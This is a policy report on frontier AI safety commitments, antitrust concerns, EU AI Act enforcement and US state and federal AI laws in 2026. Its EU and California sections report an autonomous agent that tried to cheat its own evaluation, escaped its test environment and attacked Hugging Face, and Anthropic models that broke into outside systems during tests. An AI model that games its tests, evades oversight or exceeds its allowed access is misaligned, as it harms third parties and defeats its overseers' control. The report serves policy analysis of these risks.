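The 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If new commitments count as improvements, developers strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened or removed 230. The figure also gives every commitment equal weight, although a promise to stop training a dangerous model matters more than several promises about paperwork. Zhu used Claude models, made by Anthropic, for much of the coding and for the checks on it, and no second person coded the documents independently. The coders disagreed most about how fully a company had disclosed a change, and much less about the change's direction.

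Weakening a framework doesn't necessarily break the Seoul promise, since companies may revise their approach if they publicly explain why. The figures on disclosure are therefore more troubling than those on weakening. When companies gave some explanation for a revision, readers relying on it alone could not have identified 64% of the substantive changes. That figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the right topic counts as disclosure. Companies were also more likely to leave weakened commitments out of their explanations than strengthened ones. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

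Anthropic's largest change was to drop its commitment to pause. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so because of collective action problems, since other companies carry on if one stops alone. Anthropic was open about the change, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds.

### Evidence that pledges change behaviour

The publication dates of the twelve frameworks are evidence that voluntary pledges have some effect. Seven first appeared between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the week before the summit opened. The deadline is the only obvious reason for so many companies to finish such a document in the same fortnight. However weak the frameworks are, the deadline led companies to write them, and outsiders could then criticise them.

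Some frameworks have also affected how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the company's thresholds. Zhang and colleagues note that the company activated a higher level of protection as a precaution, with tighter security for the weights and stronger defences against users who try to get round the model's restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that in 2025 several developers announced that models had triggered early warnings or might have crossed thresholds.

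In September 2026, OpenAI held back the planned release of its Astra 6.1 model after it failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Holding back a finished product costs money, so this is better evidence than any published document. But it is still OpenAI's account of its own tests, announced the day before a White House meeting on AI safety.

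Only some of these cases support international pledges. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI followed that December. The Seoul promise seems to have had the most effect on companies that did not yet have a written framework. The leading developers changed their behaviour because of rules they had already written for themselves.

### Why companies keep some promises and not others

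Reputation explains part of the pattern. The companies that present themselves as leaders on AI safety did best in the White House study, and developers are quicker to announce a strengthened commitment than a weakened one. Being well known is not enough, since Apple came last. What matters is probably a company's reputation among governments, researchers and potential employees who follow AI closely. Companies also have more reason to keep the promises that these people can see them keeping. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which is good advertising, while hardly any showed how they protected the models' weights.

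Vague wording makes it harder to catch a company breaking a promise, but it may not make companies behave worse. In the White House study, vague wording often helped companies, because the researchers gave credit for almost any constructive step towards a goal as broad as "protecting children". The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison between precise and vague promises. Twelve of twenty companies met the precise demand for a document, most of them on time or nearly so, but none of the twelve did well on the looser demand for thresholds. Thresholds are also harder to write, so the wording can't be the only reason for the poor results.

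Competition best explains why companies have rewritten their safety promises. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. Anthropic's promise to delay applies when it has a clear lead. Each clause is reasonable for one company, since holding back does little good if a rival releases the same capability, but together they let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. In July 2026 the leading developers signed a statement that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. However, competition is a poor excuse for the eight companies with no framework, because publishing one does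 not require a company to slow down.

The effect of an outside checker is the hardest to test, because almost no voluntary pledge has had one. Wang and colleagues note that the White House created no mechanism to monitor its commitments. The SaferAI researchers found that seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. As an example of what can follow, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual public report on its tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Grok 4's hacking abilities would have crossed the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, but the company removed those thresholds from the final version a month later, and nobody outside it had the authority to object.

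Anyone checking whether companies keep their promises would also need to know what the companies had changed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu found that companies failed to identify 60% of substantive changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the result makes sense because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

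### The antitrust problem

If competition weakens promises, companies could agree to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers, and an agreement to delay the release of better models looks very much like that.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the executives made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the users' subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times'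 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Amodei anticipated the difficulty. In the essay, he asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

The subscribers may well lose, because they have to prove an agreement, and several executives supporting the same idea in public is not necessarily one. But the case is continuing. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in November a federal judge refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even a weak case can discourage companies, because their lawyers will advise them to say less to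 one another.

Companies now face a lawsuit for failing to slow down as well. In November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health.

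A legal duty would remove most of the antitrust obstacle. If a statute required every developer to meet a safety standard before release, developers could comply without bargaining with one another. Even the subscribers seem to accept this route, since they say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The statute would have to set the standard itself or have a regulator set it. If it merely encouraged companies to agree on one, they might still need an antitrust exemption.

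But antitrust law does not excuse most of the failures described above, because a company can publish a framework, set a measurable threshold or hire an auditor without consulting competitors. The legal risk arises when companies want to restrain themselves jointly. This matters most for promises that would put a company at too great a competitive disadvantage if it kept them alone.

### The White House accord of September 2026

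Eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises. The one-page document is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

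The accord avoids the question of slowing down. Each company promises to put four layers of control in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

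The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. According to the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

On paper, the external auditor is an improvement on Seoul, which left outside evaluation optional. But the accord does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that it also has no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise compliance. External audits work in finance partly because companies cannot write their own accounting rules, whereas here the audited companies will develop the standards. Musk praised the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", since the alternative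 was for companies to grade only their own. The four measures send the auditors' findings to the company's board and do not mention publishing them, so the public could end up knowing less than it did about the 2023 commitments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In October he created a federal "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its job as coordinating policy and reporting within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, tasks that do not include inspecting companies.

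The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Judging by the evidence from Seoul, most will probably meet these deadlines. It will be harder to find out what the auditors were allowed to examine, and whether their findings led a company to delay a release.

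## What can the European Union's AI Act compel frontier developers to do?

The White House accord gives no public authority a right to see what the companies' auditors find, but the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand that kind of information. It can require a frontier developer to hand over safety documents and open a model to outside testers, and the Commission can ultimately order the model off the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of them.

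### Which models does the Act cover?

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems used for particular purposes. A system counts as "high-risk" if, for example, employers use it to choose job applicants or it is a safety component of a medical device. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI.

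The two labels are easy to confuse, and the difference became important in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules and left the model rules alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Omnibus is only partly a postponement, though it is widely described as one. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

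The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice should often arrive before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the stricter rules apply.

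The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

The chapter applies to models on the EU market, including those of American and Chinese companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can fall under the rules even if it only uses a model internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. That exclusion looked fairly minor until the summer of 2026, when models in testing broke into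 other organisations' computers.

### What must developers do?

*Article 53* gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
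- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, unless the model carries systemic risk. A company therefore cannot avoid the documentation duties by releasing a frontier model as open source.

Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for frontier AI. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful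 manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list goes well beyond California's definition of catastrophic risk because it includes threats to fundamental rights, which may involve no deaths or property damage.

The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Like the Seoul commitments and California's SB 53, it leaves developers to decide what "mitigate" requires for a particular model. Unlike them, it lets a regulator disagree with the developer's decision and take action.

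### How does the Code of Practice work?

Article 55 is too general for developers to work from, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more specific measures they can take. The Code draws partly on earlier voluntary commitments, and signing it is optional. A company that signs can use it to show that it is meeting its duties, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard.

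According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while Meta is the best-known large developer that did not sign. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed.

A company that follows the Code could still have to answer a claim that it has broken the Act. A formal standard would create a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator assumes at the outset that a company meeting the standard is also meeting the corresponding duties. The Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no such presumption.

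Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories. A company can lawfully refuse to sign the Code, but under Article 53 it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories increased trust and warns other companies to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

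This arrangement addresses one weakness of the Seoul commitments, which eight companies broke without legal consequence. Under the Act, a company can decline to sign the voluntary document, but it still has to satisfy the Commission that it meets the underlying duties.

### The enforcement ladder

In increasing order of severity, the Commission can request information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, request corrective measures under Article 93, and impose fines under Article 101.

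| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access that can include source code | The information supplied is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
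| Required measures | 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Market restriction | 93 | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

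The Act calls the first four steps "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum is the same whether a company breaks one of its main duties, gives misleading information, denies access to a model or ignores a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for failures over information and access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that tier does not appear in Article 101. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% is larger.

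Christoph puts a fine of 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But other EU digital laws allow higher fines, up to 4% of turnover under the data protection regulation and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

Voluntary commitments almost entirely lack an evaluation step. Under the Act, the AI Office can ask for access to a model to evaluate it, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Before asking, it may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

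The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in strict order. It can fine a company for breaking a duty without having evaluated its model. It needs an evaluation before requiring measures against a systemic risk, which could be a problem in an emergency. Article 93 does not attach that condition to restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission could arguably take the more drastic step sooner. A developer would surely challenge this in court, and the Commission would have to show why a milder measure would not be enough.

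If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations in a similar way. A binding commitment could produce results much faster than a contested fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

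The AI Office cannot inspect a company's premises to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, although inspection is a common regulatory tool. The Omnibus allows it to enter a company's premises in the EU, examine records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates, but these powers cover only AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office could therefore inspect a chatbot company's European offices over the chatbot's failure to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it has no equivalent power to search for evidence about the underlying model's biological or cyber risks.

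### What has the Commission done so far?

Two sets of incidents gave the new powers an early test. In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the agent was trying to cheat on its own evaluation and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

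Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is modest evidence that the Act was already affecting what regulators learned. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for failing to report them. The companies may also have wanted a good relationship with the Commission because it was about to gain that power.

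The AI Office issued its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than four weeks after its powers began. Mondaq describes two sets. In the first, on safety, the Office asked developers how they secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how they monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

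In October, newspapers reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called it the first enforcement test of the rules. "Investigating" may overstate what had happened, because the AI Office had sent the two companies questions about the incidents, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) explained in September that such requests come before any formal investigation.

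By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, some of the monitoring that developers describe in their safety documents may not work.

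As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, or any required measures, binding commitments, market restrictions or fines under these rules. It had also not publicly found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes during testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers are disputing whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers argue that a model still in testing is outside the Act because its developer has not yet put it on the market.

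A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes practical sense, since an agent attacking a working company is no longer just an experiment. But the exclusion for testing depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an accidental escape hardly seems to count as doing so.

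The Commission's case would be stronger for a model that was already on sale when it was tested, because the exclusion covers only activities before a model reaches the market. It would be weakest for an experimental model that the company never intended to release. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which gives the Commission another basis for asking about incidents and remedies. But if a court accepted the lawyers' reading, the Act would have a serious gap, because loss of control is one of the risks it is supposed to address, and a developer may well first encounter it while testing a new model.

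### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a non-profit, that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. The Omnibus has meanwhile given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise, and requires that the office have adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget process.

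A unit of 36 can do a fair amount if it concentrates on a few companies. It can hire independent experts, consult the Scientific Panel and have developers do much of the initial work by answering its questions. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But Christoph warns that few outsiders are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Testing several companies' models at once, while those companies keep producing new ones, would probably stretch the office badly.

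A shortage of staff makes the office more dependent on developers, which calculate their own training compute, test their own models and write the reports. In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA published an open letter arguing that the EU needs the capacity to verify developers' claims, particularly on compute and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. Suppose a company reported training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The Commission could demand its records, but without technical staff it might struggle to tell whether they were complete.

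There are some checks on false declarations. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information risks the full 3% fine. Its staff can report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain, through the procedure in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These businesses may notice missing or misleading documentation, but they are unlikely to know what happened in a developer's internal safety tests. To find that out, the AI Office needs an employee willing to come forward or its own access to the model.

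The evidence on enforcement speed is mixed. The first formal requests came quickly for a new regulator, but four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. That pace may be normal for an investigation, but a developer can release another model in the meantime. For comparison, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months under the Digital Services Act, but none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks those cases still made platforms take the law more seriously.

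The European Commission has said that informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice, and that it may use formal powers where they are not enough. Dialogue is cheaper and can lead a company to change its practices without a long court case, but outsiders find it hard to judge because they do not see what the company conceded. The open letter urges the Commission to follow its information requests with the remaining enforcement steps, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

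### Is the Act too strict or too weak?

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the Omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real, since postponing a burdensome duty does not make it lighter. This criticism of the delay is reasonable, because if the high-risk rules are badly designed, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

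That argument is weaker against the rules for frontier models, because these duties fall mainly on a few large companies and overlap with testing and documentation that most of them had already promised to do. But the general-purpose chapter covers far more than frontier developers. More than 30 companies received the requests about training data and copyright, and a small developer may find even a data summary expensive to prepare. The Commission's broad reading of the testing exclusion also makes it hard for companies to plan, because the rule's scope depends on whether an experiment goes wrong.

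Critics who find the Act too weak can point out that no developer needs the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Commission usually learns about a model's risks from its developer, and it has to build a case before it can demand that the developer reduce them. A fine or recall is of limited use after a harm that happens quickly and cannot be undone.

Defenders can reply that developers have to assess and mitigate risks throughout, not just when the regulator objects, and that they have a strong reason to do so because they could lose access to the European market. The early notification rule also gives the AI Office a chance to raise concerns before release. This reply depends on developers believing the Commission would use its stronger powers. Christoph argues that vague assurances in the first structured dialogues would lead them to believe it would not.

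The low staffing and cautious start are easier to fix than the wording of the law. The EU can hire more evaluators without passing another act, and the Commission already has the authority to examine a frontier model directly. Extending inspections to model developers, or clearly covering dangerous tests before release, would probably require legislators to amend the Act again, and they finished the last amendments only in July.

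## How far do laws in the United States and Asia bind frontier developers?

American law currently requires less of frontier developers than the EU's AI Act does. Neither California's SB 53 nor a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027 lets a regulator test a model or order it off the market. A bill in Congress would go further than both state laws and override parts of them. In Asia, China controls the release of models most tightly, though mainly to police their content. South Korea and Japan have lighter laws.

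### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has two tiers of requirements. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires any developer that has begun training a model above the 10^26 threshold to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short transparency report with every new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also have a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. These developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

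According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the framework only has to disclose whether and how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Since the state holds developers to what they publish, a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. This may reinforce the vague wording researchers found in the voluntary frameworks.

The penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also leaves a gap because it applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report an incident, but the state could not fine it under that clause for failing to do so. The National Law Review notes that private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking the law.

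New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Revenue now determines which developers face the fuller duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

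New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services that can write more detailed rules. That office will enforce some duties and the state's Attorney General will enforce others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

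### Did California's law cover the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 700 agents took part in the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

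*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. For example, a developer has to report that it lost control of a model only if someone died or was injured. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

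The agents arguably deceived OpenAI when they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But Arnold and Llerena doubt that the last condition applied, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also point out that the conditions are in the wrong order, because investigators often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how dangerous it is, until they have the information a report is supposed to provide.

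New York's law and Illinois's similar SB 315 use the same definition, so a repeat of the attack could go unreported in all three states. Even a report may contain little information, since California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Regulators would learn about serious injuries from the news anyway. They are more likely to need reports of near misses inside a company, which the law mostly doesn't cover.

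OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state has already begun to add some outside checks through two laws from September 2026, described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. SB 813 directs a state agency to write rules for independent organisations that verify AI models. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire these verifiers or auditors.

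### How have officials used older laws?

SB 53 drew an early complaint in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The dispute shows that rules could be hard to enforce when the regulated company writes them.

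California has relied on older law to pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

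Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major developer has identified. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

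The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, though the total will depend on how the court counts violations. The state also wants an order requiring monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That order could matter more than the money, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own security measures.

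A coalition from 15 states, led by Iowa's Attorney General, also wants information about the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls this the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. By late October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. These actions are demands for information and do not establish that anyone broke the law.

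The advantage of older laws is that a claim such as nuisance does not depend on how much compute a model used or whether the harm meets a technical definition of an incident. But a developer learns what the law required only after a court has examined what went wrong, possibly years later.

### What is the federal position?

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

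An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order. The risk of losing money could still discourage a state from passing a new law.

Only Congress can preempt state AI laws directly. On 20 March 2026, the White House sent it a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption clause.

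The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, and met opposition from left and right. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees.

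### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's 10^26 threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. It adds a federal regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor could not have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer would publish the audit report with permitted redactions.

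The biggest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, that organisation would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Neither California's law nor the Seoul commitments require this judgement. Comparing everyday benefits with a small chance of mass death is very difficult, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

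A developer would have to tell the assessor and the Under Secretary how it planned to respond to any recommendations, but the penalty clause doesn't list refusing to carry them out as a violation. If the danger were imminent, the assessor would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

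The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a full finding, which would normally last no more than 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new evidence. Courts could review final orders. Anyone who deliberately broke one could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill also defines safety incidents more broadly, counting loss of control even if nobody is injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute whether the term covers an escape that staff quickly stop.

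| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Bill in committee |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years |
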